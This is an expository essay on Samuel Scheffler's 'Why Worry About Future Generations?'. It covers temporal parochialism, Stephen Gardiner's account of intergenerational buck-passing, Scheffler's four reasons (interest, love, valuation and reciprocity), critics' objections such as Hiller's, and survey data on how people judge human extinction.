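# Samuel Scheffler's Why Worry About Future Generations? and its four reasons for caring about people not yet born

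## The book, its question and why later generations are neglected

Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) is a short book of moral philosophy about why people alive now should care what happens to people who will live long after them. Scheffler teaches philosophy and law at New York University and works on ethics, political philosophy and the theory of value. He has long criticised utilitarianism, the view that we should always bring about as much welfare as possible, for demanding too much of people. He argues in the book that we already have strong reasons to want humanity to survive and do well, because of things we are attached to now. He groups these reasons into four kinds (interest, love, valuation and reciprocity) and thinks them stronger than any that rest on a general duty to do good.

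The book grew out of three public lectures at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *2015 Lectures* page lists them as the 2015 Uehiro Lectures, but they took place early in 2016; Dominic Wilkinson reported on the first in *Not content with temporal parochialism* in January, the day after Scheffler gave it. The lectures were titled "Temporal Parochialism and Its Discontents", "Reasons to Worry" and "Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations". Scheffler kept the first and last titles for the book's opening and closing chapters. The middle lecture became two chapters, one on interest and love and the other on valuation and reciprocity. The remaining one of the book's five chapters is "Attachment and Axiology".

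Scheffler had already written about the subject in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he meant the life that other people go on living after one's own death, not the survival of the soul. He used thought experiments such as the infertility scenario, in which nobody has any more children, to argue that much of what we do would lose its point for us if we knew that humanity was about to end. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, call the new book "very much the sequel". The earlier book was mainly about how far our own lives depend on a human future, while the later one works out what reasons for concern follow. Their one serious misgiving about both books is that Scheffler barely engages with earlier writing on the question, such as David Heyd's *Genethics* (1992), so a newcomer could easily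 think he was the first to study it.

### What the book asks

Scheffler asks how future generations matter to us, whereas philosophers more often ask what we owe them. Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, observes that most work on justice between generations asks the second question, and so treats later people as dependants whom we look after at a net loss to ourselves. Scheffler's question covers our duties to later people, but also their place in our hopes, our plans and our sense of what is worth doing. A composer may think she owes nothing to listeners in the year 2300 and still care a great deal whether there will be any. Meijers and Wolters point out that the book does not offer an account of our obligations to later people, or of which future would be best. Scheffler is trying to spell out reasons that he thinks most of us already have for caring about them.

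The literature Scheffler is reacting to relies on two ideas, beneficence and population axiology. Beneficence is the moral principle that we should promote people's welfare. In its impartial form, everyone's welfare counts the same, whether they live now or in the twenty-fourth century. Suppose a government must choose between two energy policies, and the same people will exist whichever it picks. Beneficence favours the policy that leaves them better off overall. But a large policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it has changed who exists and how many. Say one policy leads to a world of five billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and the other to a world of ten billion with a welfare of 6 each. The second world has more total welfare (60 billion against 50 billion) but a lower average. Hardly anybody lives in both worlds,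 so we can't compare the policies by asking which is better for the people concerned. A population axiology is a theory that ranks whole worlds like these by how good they are. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and the puzzles they have met in looking for one make up much of population ethics.

In the book's opening chapter, *Temporal Parochialism and Its Discontents*, Scheffler describes many of his colleagues as looking for a principle of beneficence that would solve those puzzles, and he proposes a different approach. By Wilkinson's account of the lecture version, he wanted a new approach because he found non-utilitarian answers largely missing and utilitarian ones unpalatable, since the number of possible future people outweighs every interest of our own.

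### Why "generations"

Scheffler deliberately writes of future generations, where others write of future people. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, quotes the relevant pages. Scheffler says we think of the people of the future as an ordered series of generations, each producing the next, rather than "simply as an unstructured group" (p. 15). The same succession produced us, and he calls those who come later "our successors" (p. 16).

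As Crocker reads him, Scheffler does not treat the order of generations as a reason to care more about the next few than about remote ones. Generations consist of individuals with ancestors and descendants, but no "particular line of individual descent" has special importance, our own included (p. 17), and Scheffler calls it reductionist to see our successors purely as biological offspring. Humanity's survival, in the sense we care about, means that the chain of generations continues for a good long time (p. 60). If the species died out and somehow started again from frozen embryos ten thousand years later, human beings would exist again, but the chain would have been broken.

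Crocker doubts that the chain of generations is what matters, and thinks our reasons for caring about future people depend mostly on culture, broadly understood. In one thought experiment, aliens carry off the population of Kathmandu and raise its descendants in total ignorance of human culture and history. The line of descent is intact, but Crocker thinks most of Scheffler's reasons for caring about those descendants would lapse, leaving only beneficence and perhaps love. In another, aliens crash on Earth among the last few elderly humans and enthusiastically take up our culture. Crocker expects these last humans to regret the end of humanity less than they would if its culture were dying too.

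The kidnapping case shows that unbroken descent is not enough. It is less clear how much this damages Scheffler's view, because one generation produces the next "in the familiar way" (p. 15) partly by raising and teaching it, which the aliens prevent. Crocker also allows that Scheffler could exclude science fiction because he was writing about the real world and its probable futures, where culture can be passed on only from one generation to the next.

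### Temporal parochialism

Scheffler's explanation of why we think so little about the generations after us starts from a contrast he drew in the first lecture. Our moral concern has widened in space, and we now recognise and care that what we do affects people on the other side of the planet. But we have also become more isolated in time, which Scheffler calls temporal parochialism. We treat our ancestors' moral concerns as having no bearing on our own age, and we struggle to feel moved by the plight of our descendants.

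What he thinks we lack is ideas, more than goodwill. In the summary of the lecture that appears on the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* podcast page, he lists the gaps. Most people in contemporary liberal societies have no developed view about the value of human continuity, that is, of there going on being human beings at all. They have none about which values they hope will flourish later on. And they have none about the norms that should govern their own activities, either where these affect later generations or where they make sense only if there will be some. (In the book's version "most of us" has become "many of us".)

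Political speech gives some support to this. In *We Never Had Paris* (2026), an attack on the Paris climate agreement, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner collects what leaders said when they concluded it in 2015. François Hollande told the delegates that they could stand proudly before their children and grandchildren, and Ban Ki-moon spoke of looking children and grandchildren in the eye. An EU commissioner had talked in the same way about the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Speakers also used the phrase "future generations", but the descendants they pictured were no more distant than grandchildren.

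Scheffler ends his diagnosis by claiming that we are nonetheless "hardly indifferent" to the fate of our successors. His evidence is how heated public argument is over issues like climate change, which he takes to show that we hold commitments we have not yet put into words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because climate policy also affects many people who are already alive or will be born in our lifetimes. Scheffler himself remarked in the lecture that it is easier to see why we would make sacrifices for people with whom we might have relationships. Someone could fight hard for a climate treaty without any thought of the year 2300. Our conduct also seems to count against his claim. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023), a critique of Scheffler's earlier book, opens with the observation that, judging by our behaviour, we may not value future generations much, at least compared with present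 ones.

Scheffler describes temporal parochialism in both the lecture summary and the chapter's abstract, but does not say in either what caused it. Wilkinson's report mentions this isolation in time alongside globalisation, but does not say that one produced the other. Crocker treats parochialism as the cause of the world's feeble response to climate change, a stronger claim than Scheffler makes in either summary.

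Scheffler's later chapter, *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2025), starts from the premise that humanity will survive problems like climate change and nuclear proliferation only if enough people have a strong and stable motive to solve them. A sense of moral obligation may be too weak or unreliable to supply that motive alone, which would leave what he calls a "potentially disabling motivational deficit". Our other reasons for caring about our successors can help to fill this gap alongside the moral ones. The diagnosis therefore matters in practice, since people can hardly draw on reasons they have never noticed. The argument also assumes that a shortage of motive is a large part of the problem.

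### Gardiner's rival explanation

Gardiner, who edited the handbook in which that chapter appeared, has spent some twenty-five years developing a different account. He thinks much of the trouble comes from the position that every generation occupies. *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017) sets this out with an idealised model in which generations follow one another without overlapping and each cares only about what happens in its own time. Some goods are front-loaded, meaning that they benefit the generation that produces them and burden later ones. Back-loaded goods do the reverse. Each generation will then produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones. Gardiner calls this buck-passing, and its result the tyranny of the contemporary.

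The 2026 version shows how the damage accumulates. Each group in a sequence can do something that brings it a modest benefit, *b*, but imposes a severe cost, *c*, on every later group. If they all do it, the second group bears *c*, the third bears 2*c*, and so on, so the *n*th group ends up with *b* − (*n* − 1)*c*. Since *c* is larger than *b*, every group but the first would have been better off if all had held back. But when a group's turn comes, the costs from its predecessors are already fixed, and it still gains *b* by acting. It cannot bargain with groups that are dead or unborn.

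Real people are not like the groups in the model, but Gardiner offers three explanations for why they might behave like them. The first is ruthlessness, meaning that they care only about their own generation's interests. The second is shallowness, a mistaken, consumption-heavy idea of the good life that harms both them and their successors. The third, which he thinks is the most important, is obliviousness. People may care about later generations, but markets, and governments with an election every three to five years, cannot register that concern or turn it into policy, so the outcome is the same as if nobody cared.

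If Scheffler's diagnosis is right, we should find neglect even where caring about posterity requires no sacrifice. For instance, we seldom ask what we would like our successors to value. We should also neglect the past, though we usually gain little by doing so. And people who acquire better ideas about human continuity should start to act differently even if their incentives stay the same. If Gardiner's diagnosis is right, we should find neglect mainly where we get the benefits and later generations bear the burdens, as with carbon emissions, nuclear waste and soil erosion. We should find much less of it where looking after posterity also benefits us now. Better ideas would change little until institutions changed too. Gardiner also expects what he calls shadow solutions, agreements that leaders present as victories for posterity but that mainly serve people now in power.

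Climate policy has gone much as Gardiner expected. In 2011 he sketched a simple model in which action would be very weak from 1990 to 2009 and better but still modest from 2010 to 2029. *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, his 2026 reply to critics, cites the UN Environment Programme's finding that emissions reached a new high in 2024, 2.3% above the year before. He counts a quarter-century of this as an explanatory success. It is some success, but the test was not severe. The first period had already ended when he published the model, and because he predicts that shadow solutions will grow more ambitious as the danger nears, both failure and partial progress fit his theory.

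The price of energy is a sharper test of the incentive explanation. Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, reports an objection by the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf: renewables are now cheaper than fossil fuels, so cutting emissions no longer means that we pay and only later generations benefit. If incentives alone explained emissions, they should now be falling, but they have kept rising. Fritsch argues that investors follow profit rather than price, that subsidies (7 trillion dollars in 2022, on an IMF estimate) help keep fossil fuels more profitable, and that fossil fuel companies have great influence over governments. This is a struggle within the present generation, and neither a lack of ideas nor a conflict between generations fully explains it. Gardiner accepts part of this. He calls his own analysis a "necessary and central part" of the diagnosis but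 not a sufficient one, and adds that the Soviet command economies, which were not capitalist, also had a poor environmental record.

Scheffler and Gardiner can both be right, then, unless we take the ruthless version of the model, which contradicts Scheffler's claim that we are hardly indifferent. Obliviousness, by contrast, requires that claim to be true. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, brings the two views closer still. She notes that Gardiner's list of obstacles includes a lack of adequate concepts for thinking about the long-term future, which is nearly the same as temporal parochialism. She also describes how people who do care pass the buck, like the lecturer who explains the climate crisis to students and ends by telling them that their generation can solve it.

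It remains unclear whether the poverty of our ideas about the future or the incentive to neglect later generations comes first. Gardiner holds that the temptation to pass on burdens corrupts the way we talk about the future, so the poverty of our ideas could be an effect of the incentives. That would not explain why we have also lost touch with our ancestors, if we have. Scheffler made that observation in a lecture, and Wilkinson's report includes no evidence for it. The order matters for the remedy. Gardiner wants a global constitutional convention to design institutions that would protect future generations, but he says no such reform will succeed unless people already have genuine concern for those generations. He considers whether they do an empirical question, though he is optimistic. Scheffler's four reasons, if they hold up, explain what that concern consists of, but institutions would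 still be needed to act on it.

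## Reasons of interest and reasons of love

Scheffler discusses interest and love together in the book's second chapter, and he arrives at both through the infertility scenario. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which people all over the world become infertile and an ageing population waits for the species to end. *Death and the Afterlife* also had a doomsday scenario, in which an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your own death. Altshuler (2020) observes in *The Significance of Future Generations* that a reader of that version may think first of the loved ones the asteroid would kill. The infertility scenario removes that distraction because everyone now alive lives out a normal life.

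Scheffler expects that most of us would find the prospect "unbearably depressing" (p. 42) and that many activities we now think worthwhile would lose their appeal (p. 43). He concludes that the value of much of what we do depends on humanity surviving long after we are gone, to a degree we do not always recognise (p. 44). In the earlier book he imagined a world of "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair". He offers these predictions as conjectures and addresses them mainly to readers who do not expect a personal life after death.

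P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* is poor evidence for reasons of interest and love. Avram Hiller points out in *Valuing the "afterlife"* that society in the book breaks down partly because people hoard goods, knowing that nobody younger will look after them in old age. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film, the factions keep fighting even after a baby is born. Some of the misery in both comes from people's ordinary fear for themselves. A fair version of the thought experiment has to set that fear aside, perhaps by supposing that machines or ample savings will provide for the last old people.

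### The argument from interest

The argument has four steps:

1. Many of the activities we value owe some or all of their value to humanity's surviving long after our deaths.
2. If humanity were about to end, those activities would lose that value, and we would be much less able to lead what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, lives full of pursuits we can engage in wholeheartedly.
3. It is in our interest to lead such lives.
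4. So we have an interest in humanity's survival, and a reason to help secure it.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Scheffler supports with three kinds of case (pp. 46–54). Some activities, such as cancer research (his main example), early childhood education and making bridges safer in earthquakes, aim at a distant goal. The people who do this work expect most of the benefit to come after they die. Other activities preserve a heritage and hand it on. Altshuler mentions rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking, and remarks that it is hard to picture someone growing passionate about brewing beer without wanting there to be brewers later. The remaining activities, such as history, literature and the social sciences, help us to think about human societies "more creatively, more insightfully, more imaginatively" (p. 51), and about what they might become. The narrator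 of James's novel, a historian, calls history the least rewarding discipline for a dying species. Scheffler thinks that in all these activities we also enjoy being part of something larger than ourselves, and he extends the point to journalism and organised sport (pp. 48–50).

The cases are not equally strong. Cancer research may survive the infertility scenario better than Scheffler supposes, because the youngest people alive would need treatment for another eighty years or so, and an aging population would have high rates of cancer. A cure that took fifty years to find would still save many lives. Preserving a language and training apprentices would lose more of their value, since their whole purpose is for someone to take over.

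Other activities hardly seem to need successors. In replies published with the earlier book, Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf argued that making art and having friends would still be worthwhile without them, and Wolf thought that our relationships might come to matter more. Altshuler answers that even a drummer working out a solo in private tends to have an audience in mind. But Scheffler grants that plenty of pursuits would keep their value, so he and these critics disagree mostly about how many would and how much value they would keep.

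Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, presses the doubt by asking why humanity should be any different from a dying person, who can still find much value in the time that remains. The comparison is inexact because a dying scientist can leave her results to colleagues and a dying cook can leave her recipes to her children, while the last generation would have no one to leave anything to. Yet dying people also enjoy music, meals and company, which don't depend on having heirs. Rulli's comparison is therefore an objection to any claim that life would become worthless, but a much weaker objection to the claim that it would become poorer.

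How much poorer people's lives would be also depends on when they learn that they are the last generation. Hiller notes that anyone who has spent years working towards a goal will despair on learning that it is out of reach, whatever the goal was. Part of the gloom in the infertility scenario would be this kind of disappointment. In 2013 Scheffler thought it implausible that disappointment could explain all of the gloom. He is probably right, but people who had known from childhood that they were the last might have built their lives around other things, and we have little idea how well those lives would go.

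### From interest to love

Scheffler does not want to rest the case on interest alone, and his reasons for this lead to reasons of love. Meijers and Wolters report two of them. First, the end of humanity would shock and sadden us, and we would feel it as a loss in its own right, not only as an interruption of our work (p. 55). Second, people choose to devote their lives to activities whose greatest benefits may come only after their deaths (p. 56), which would be odd if they did not care about the people who would benefit. On Scheffler's account, we have a large interest in humanity's survival partly because that survival already matters to us (p. 57). A grandmother who saves for her grandchild's education suffers a setback if the money disappears, but only because she already cared about the child.

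Scheffler calls this prior concern love of humanity (p. 62). Its object is the continuing chain of generations, under conditions in which people can flourish. As with love for a person, someone who has it tends to feel distress when what she loves is threatened, and sees reasons to protect it. Scheffler quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who admitted to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for the continuation of human life and thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped. Scheffler thinks most of us seldom notice this love because we take it for granted that humanity will go on.

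Grief at the thought of human extinction is better evidence of love for humanity than long-term projects are. Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, objects that some people's work on long-term improvements cannot show that most people care about humanity, just as some people playing tennis cannot show that everybody likes it. A cancer researcher may also be motivated by patients she has met, or by interest in the scientific problem. Such motives explain the grief less easily, provided that people would feel it.

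In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) reached a similar view of Scheffler's earlier book. He thinks our attachment to humanity supports Scheffler's conclusion, but our contribution to its future does not. Meijers and Wolters also suspect that love is fundamental and that interest follows from it. They then ask whether our love of humanity is justified, a question that divides Scheffler from his utilitarian critics more generally.

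### Does interest add anything?

If reasons of interest depend on reasons of love, they may add nothing as a separate kind of reason. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher sympathetic to the utilitarian approach, presented this problem to Scheffler as a dilemma in a 2019 review for the journal *Ethics*. Suppose first that reasons of interest are prudential, so that I should protect future generations because my own life goes better if they exist. Reasons of interest are then independent of the other reasons, but Greaves finds it "grotesque" to give them much weight, because the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake and my motive is to feel better about my life as I cycle to work or hang out the laundry.

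Scheffler rejects that reading as a misunderstanding of his earlier book (pp. 53–57). But if our interest arises because future generations already matter, Greaves asks, in what sense do they matter? If they matter *to us*, interest reduces to love, or to our valuing other things that need a human future. If they matter regardless of who cares about them, this is the utilitarian account again. Either way, interest gives us no new reason for concern. She adds that wanting future generations to need us is common but not obviously healthy.

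The best reply accepts that interest derives from something else but denies that this makes it redundant as a reason. Altshuler finds the basic idea in Simone de Beauvoir, who held that our projects determine what matters to us, and so what our interest is, rather than serving a self-interest we already had. If a person's projects fail, she suffers a loss in addition to whatever else is lost. A child's death is bad for the child and also wrecks the parents' lives. The parents' loss depends on their love, but it is a second loss, and it gives other people a reason to act. A neighbour who has never met a sick child could want the child to recover for the parents' sake.

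Something similar holds for future generations. Meijers and Wolters suggest that if justice requires us to protect people's capacity to pursue their own idea of a good life, and if that capacity depends on there being successors, then we may owe it to our contemporaries to protect the human future. Someone with no love of humanity could have this reason, and love alone could not provide it. Nor does it rest on the welfare of future people. So one person's interest in having successors can give other people a reason that love does not.

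This also removes most of the grotesqueness, which comes from treating prudence as the main reason. Visiting a sick friend chiefly because you would be lonely without her is unattractive, even though losing her would be bad for you. Greaves is still right about the individual case. The less a person cares about what happens after her death, the fewer long-term projects she is likely to have, and the less she loses if humanity ends. Appeals to self-interest will therefore be weakest for the people who most need persuading.

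### Hiller's charge of fallacy

Both arguments rely on our reactions to the infertility scenario, and Hiller thinks Scheffler misread those reactions. Hiller mainly disputes the 2013 book's claim that it matters more to us that people we do not know come into existence than that we ourselves survive. Scheffler's evidence was that everyone now alive will die fairly soon and nobody treats this as a catastrophe, but we would regard the absence of successors as one.

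Hiller replies that in *The Children of Men* the present generation will die and no one will follow it. People find this *combination* catastrophic, so their reaction cannot show which part is worse. He compares this to someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If having both is worth 110, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because the traveller dies, then losing the apples lowers the value by 10, and losing the oranges after that lowers it by 100. It would be a mistake to infer that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because the traveller could have lost the oranges first. The inference wrongly assumes that the value of the two together is the sum of their separate values.

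Hiller also gives the human case toy numbers. In his example, we value a world in which we live on indefinitely and also have successors at 11,000, our actual situation at 10,000, and the infertility scenario at 100. Scheffler's comparison leaves out a fourth world, in which we live on indefinitely but nobody comes after us. We care more about our own survival than about having successors if that world is worth 10,500 to us, but less if it is worth 500. The reactions Scheffler describes are consistent with both figures. Hiller suspects that many people would choose the fourth world over the actual one, though he admits that this is armchair conjecture.

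The objection succeeds against the comparative claim. It does less damage to the 2018 arguments, which require only that the end of humanity would be a great loss to us, not a greater one than our own deaths. Hiller tries to extend the objection to Scheffler's statement that our devastation at the prospect "reveals some limits to our egoism" (p. 54), suggesting that we may want to belong to something larger only because our lives are short, and might lose interest in other people if we could live indefinitely. That may be so, but a concern can be genuine even if we would not have had it in other circumstances. Many parents love their children even though they would have cared little about children if they had never had any.

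Another of Hiller's examples is more troubling for the argument from love. In an old story, Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, then insists that he acted selfishly because leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered that it would not have bothered him unless he already cared about the pigs, and Scheffler argues in much the same way from our distress to our love. But Hiller says that if Lincoln would happily take a pill to get rid of the feeling, it is doubtful that he values pigs at all. The same test can be applied to Scheffler's argument, using a pill that would make us indifferent to human extinction. Someone who would take it just for peace of mind has the distress without the love, while someone who would refuse because people *ought* to mind extinction has what Scheffler describes. Hiller has "no objection" to the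 later book's passages on love and on being part of something larger. He thinks philosophers should work with social scientists to find out how people actually value the future.

### What people say about extinction

The psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. They then asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. In Britain 83% ranked them in that order from best to worst, as did 88% in the United States. The researchers wanted to know whether people think the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is worse than the step from 80% dead to everybody dead, or the reverse. People who choose the second step think extinction uniquely bad, since only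 that step ends the human future. Other groups saw altered versions, including one in which the catastrophe leaves people sterile and kills no one. The figures below are shares of those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people sterile | 47% | 29% |
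| Kills people, with a prompt to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, with a wonderful future for humanity if it survives | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is very close to the infertility scenario. About half the British participants and fewer than three in ten of the Americans thought losing the last fifth of human fertility was worse than losing the first four-fifths, and the American result did not differ significantly from the version with killings. If the end of the chain of generations filled most people with special dread, we might expect more people to give that answer. But participants were asked which outcome is worse, not how they would feel or whether they would go on with their work. Mass sterility short of extinction would also be terrible for everyone who wants children.

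Prompting participants to consider the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. This fits Scheffler's view that we care about our successors but rarely think about them, but it fits equally well with the view that people had no settled opinion until someone suggested one. Describing a wonderful future raised the share much further, which agrees with his emphasis on flourishing as well as survival. But that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell which part of the text changed their answers.

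A newer set of surveys gives somewhat lower figures. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity died out within the next hundred years. The share answering "bad" was 69% and 66% in two American samples (185 and 251 people) and 70% in a Chinese sample (143 people). Between 21% and 27% answered "neither", and 7% to 9% "good". Nearly a third of the participants therefore did not report even the mildest form of the attitude that Scheffler attributes to "us", though he does say that he means familiar but not universal tendencies (pp. 3–4).

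The researchers also gave participants a list of possible reasons. Participants most strongly endorsed the reasons that extinction would mean the loss of all human progress, that it would breach our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The first is close to Scheffler's concern with heritage, and the second is the kind of moral reason he thinks philosophers have overrated. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When the other sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. If these answers express love for humanity, most people still put more immediate needs first. None of these surveys asked whether people's own projects would lose their point, which is the most important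 question for assessing the argument from interest.

### What the love is for

Even those who would grieve in the infertility scenario may not be grieving for humanity. The political philosopher Avner de-Shalit holds that we care about the future of our own community because it carries on the ideas and values that make up our identity. Westerink observes that the infertility scenario cannot rule this out, since every community dies out along with the species. To separate concern for one's community from concern for humanity, she describes a world with only two communities, which have sometimes been rivals. A meteorite is about to destroy the first, whose members can save the second by warning it. She expects them to prefer that the others survive. They surely would, but ordinary concern for the living would be enough to explain why. A better test would leave everyone alive and make only the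 first community infertile. If its members cared whether their old rivals had descendants, their concern would reach beyond their own group. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (*Inquiry*, 2025) defends a similar view at greater length, and uses our reactions to a series of possible futures to argue that we do love humanity, though only in a qualified sense.

R. Jay Wallace and Crocker also differ on what "humanity" means here. In an article on Scheffler's book, Wallace argues that we love it in an "enriched rather than a reductively biological sense", as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. Crocker keeps love closer to biology. He takes it to be affection for our species because it is ours, and assigns culture to Scheffler's other three reasons. He sees no reason why our love should not extend to people cloned from Egyptian mummies,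 or from the bones of the very early *Homo sapiens* found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, however unfamiliar the way they came to exist.

The two views diverge over Crocker's kidnapped city, where he thought that love might survive the loss of human culture. On Wallace's account, love would have much less basis there, because the descendants would no longer carry on the meanings that make humanity lovable. The aliens who inherit *Hamlet* do carry on those meanings but are not our species, so Wallace can explain why their arrival would console the last humans only partly. His view seems to better explain what people would mourn, if the survey participants who put the loss of human progress near the top are any guide. Crocker thinks that our attitude to artificial intelligence as an heir to our culture would depend almost entirely on whether we believed it could be conscious.

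Wallace argues that loving humanity gives us reasons to want the species and its culture to thrive, but not reasons to be concerned directly about the fate of individual future people. The two concerns could also conflict. Wallace mentions a worry found in Nietzsche, that a society which met everybody's basic needs might be hostile to great cultural achievement. Somebody who loved humanity only in the enriched sense would then have a reason to regret a future in which nearly everyone was comfortable.

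## Reasons of valuation and reasons of reciprocity

Someone who feels little for humanity as a whole may still care a great deal about choral music, mathematics or the village she grew up in. Scheffler's reasons of valuation start from such attachments and depend on what he means by valuing something. In *The Afterlife*, the Berkeley lectures that became *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) described valuing as a set of attitudes with three main parts. You believe that the thing is valuable. You are emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, pleased when it thrives and upset when it is harmed, and you consider those feelings appropriate. You also treat facts about it as reasons for you to act.

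Judging a thing valuable is therefore only one part of valuing it. In the third of his Oxford lectures, Scheffler imagined an antique rug that has been in someone's family for generations. If the owner values it, she has reasons to look after it that other people do not have, and that she does not have for other antique rugs. She may agree that a rug in the local museum is finer, and she may have some reason to help save a stranger's heirloom, but she has a special reason to protect her own rug from moths.

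### The future of value

Scheffler sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If the owner of the rug didn't mind moths eating it, we would doubt that she valued it. She also wants it to last beyond her own lifetime, and wishes like this are one reason people write wills. One exception, which Westerink mentions, is a good dinner with friends. Nobody wants it to go on forever, though people who enjoy such dinners do want there to be more of them.

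Much of what we value cannot last without people. Scheffler's examples, which Greaves quotes in her review, include beautiful singing, intimate friendship, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness (p. 70). A rug might survive human extinction, but no one would be left to value it. As Westerink explains, Scheffler thinks we want both the things we value and the activity of valuing to continue. The end of humanity would end both, so he writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value" (p. 70). Anyone who values things that depend on people therefore has a reason to want humanity to continue.

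The step from the rug to singing is not simple. A choir member may value her own choir and her friends there, but in a century all of them will be gone whether or not humanity survives. To have a reason of valuation to care about the year 2300, she has to value choral singing as a practice. Scheffler can allow this, because he counts practices and ways of life among the things people value. It is plausible for singing, since people mourn the decline of languages and crafts they hardly use. It is less plausible for kindness. Most of us think kindness is good wherever it occurs, but it is hard to see how we could be attached to kindness in general as the owner is attached to her rug. If we only judge it valuable, then by Scheffler's distinction we have no reason of *valuation* to want it to continue.

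Scheffler acknowledged in the Berkeley lectures that the destruction of the Earth would end torture, oppression and genocide, and that it is not immediately obvious whether the losses would exceed the gains. He thought that few of us would respond by trying to add them up, and inferred that we care about more than getting the best consequences. That may be true of our reactions, but it doesn't show that the balance of gains and losses is irrelevant. Someone who expected the coming centuries to be mostly miserable could value singing and still think that the reason it gave them to want humanity to survive was outweighed.

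How much valuation adds to love of humanity depends on how we understand that love. If it is affection for our species, as Crocker thinks, valuation adds a lot. If our descendants were healthy and contented but had forgotten music, science and all our stories, affection for the species would give us little to regret, but anyone who valued those things would have reason to regret their loss. If we love humanity in Wallace's enriched sense, as the bearer of a culture, that love already gives us many of the same reasons as valuation. Even then, valuation gives music lovers who don't care for people a reason to worry about future generations.

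Reasons of valuation also depend less on unbroken transmission from one generation to the next. Crocker imagines that some of the value our generation has added to the culture becomes unavailable for several generations and is then recovered. He thinks that knowing this would happen would not drive us to despair, whereas global infertility would. This seems right for *Hamlet*, which can be stored and read later, but not for skills that people can learn only from a living teacher.

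Greaves objects more generally that Scheffler's appeals to love and valuation describe the fact that we care but leave open why we should. Instead of asking why we should worry about future generations, we now ask why we should value the continuation of beautiful singing after our deaths, and she finds the two questions "not so very different". The definition of valuing partly answers this objection. Valuing something includes believing that it is valuable and that our feelings about it are appropriate, so a person who values singing can be mistaken, and we can ask for her grounds. She will probably find it easier to explain what is good about singing than why she should care about strangers in 2300, so the new question is an improvement. Greaves could reply that the reason then comes from the goodness of singing rather than from anyone's attachment to it.

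### The obstacle to reciprocity

The fourth reason, reciprocity, is more surprising, because later people seem unable to do anything for us. Joseph Addison told of an old college fellow who grumbled that we are always doing something for posterity and said he would like to see posterity do something for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the standard view that people who are not alive at the same time do not cooperate or exchange anything, so there is no direct reciprocity between them. The entry lists Scheffler among the philosophers who disagree.

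Corvino calls this the non-reciprocity problem, and it is most serious for theories on which justice consists of terms everyone accepts because everyone gains. If two farmers harvest more together than they would apart, each has a reason to leave the other a share large enough to keep him cooperating. A person born in 2200 has no labour to withhold from us and cannot punish us for ruining the climate. Some philosophers conclude that justice does not cover later people, or that we should stop basing it on reciprocity.

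Others appeal to *indirect* reciprocity, in which we repay one generation by giving to another. In the descending form, we received a great deal from our ancestors and owe something similar to our successors. In the ascending form, we pay the pensions of the old and expect the young to pay ours. Corvino argues that both depend too much on circumstances. A grandmother can threaten to disinherit a daughter who is squandering the granddaughter's money, but she loses that threat once she has handed the money over or died. Pensions can break down when the population shrinks, since workers may do better to abandon the old and save for themselves. He doesn't think an appeal to fairness solves this problem either, because if you buy me lunch and then have to flee the city for ever, I don't owe lunch to a random stranger.

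### Mutual dependence

Scheffler thinks the reciprocity between us and our successors is direct. In the book, he holds that we stand in relations of "genuine mutual dependence" with them (pp. 71–72), though he accepts in his 2025 handbook chapter that we cannot interact with people of the distant future in any straightforward sense. They depend on us causally, because our actions affect whether they will exist and what resources and institutions they will have. We depend on them for confidence in the value of our activities and for our peace of mind (pp. 73–74), which Meijers and Wolters call evaluative and emotional dependence.

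None of this requires the future to act on the past. Suppose a woman plants an avenue of oaks and works cheerfully because she expects people to walk under them in 2150. Her expectation exists now and rests on what she knows now. Whether the planting is as worthwhile as she thinks depends partly on whether anybody does walk there, but this isn't backward causation either, just as next week's weather determines whether today's forecast is correct without changing the forecast.

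The example also shows that the two kinds of dependence are unequal. Peace of mind depends only on what we believe. If everyone had become sterile this morning without noticing, we would be just as calm this afternoon, and a convincing lie could keep us calm for years. But the value of the oak avenue depends on actual people. Scheffler needs evaluative dependence more because it ties us to our successors themselves.

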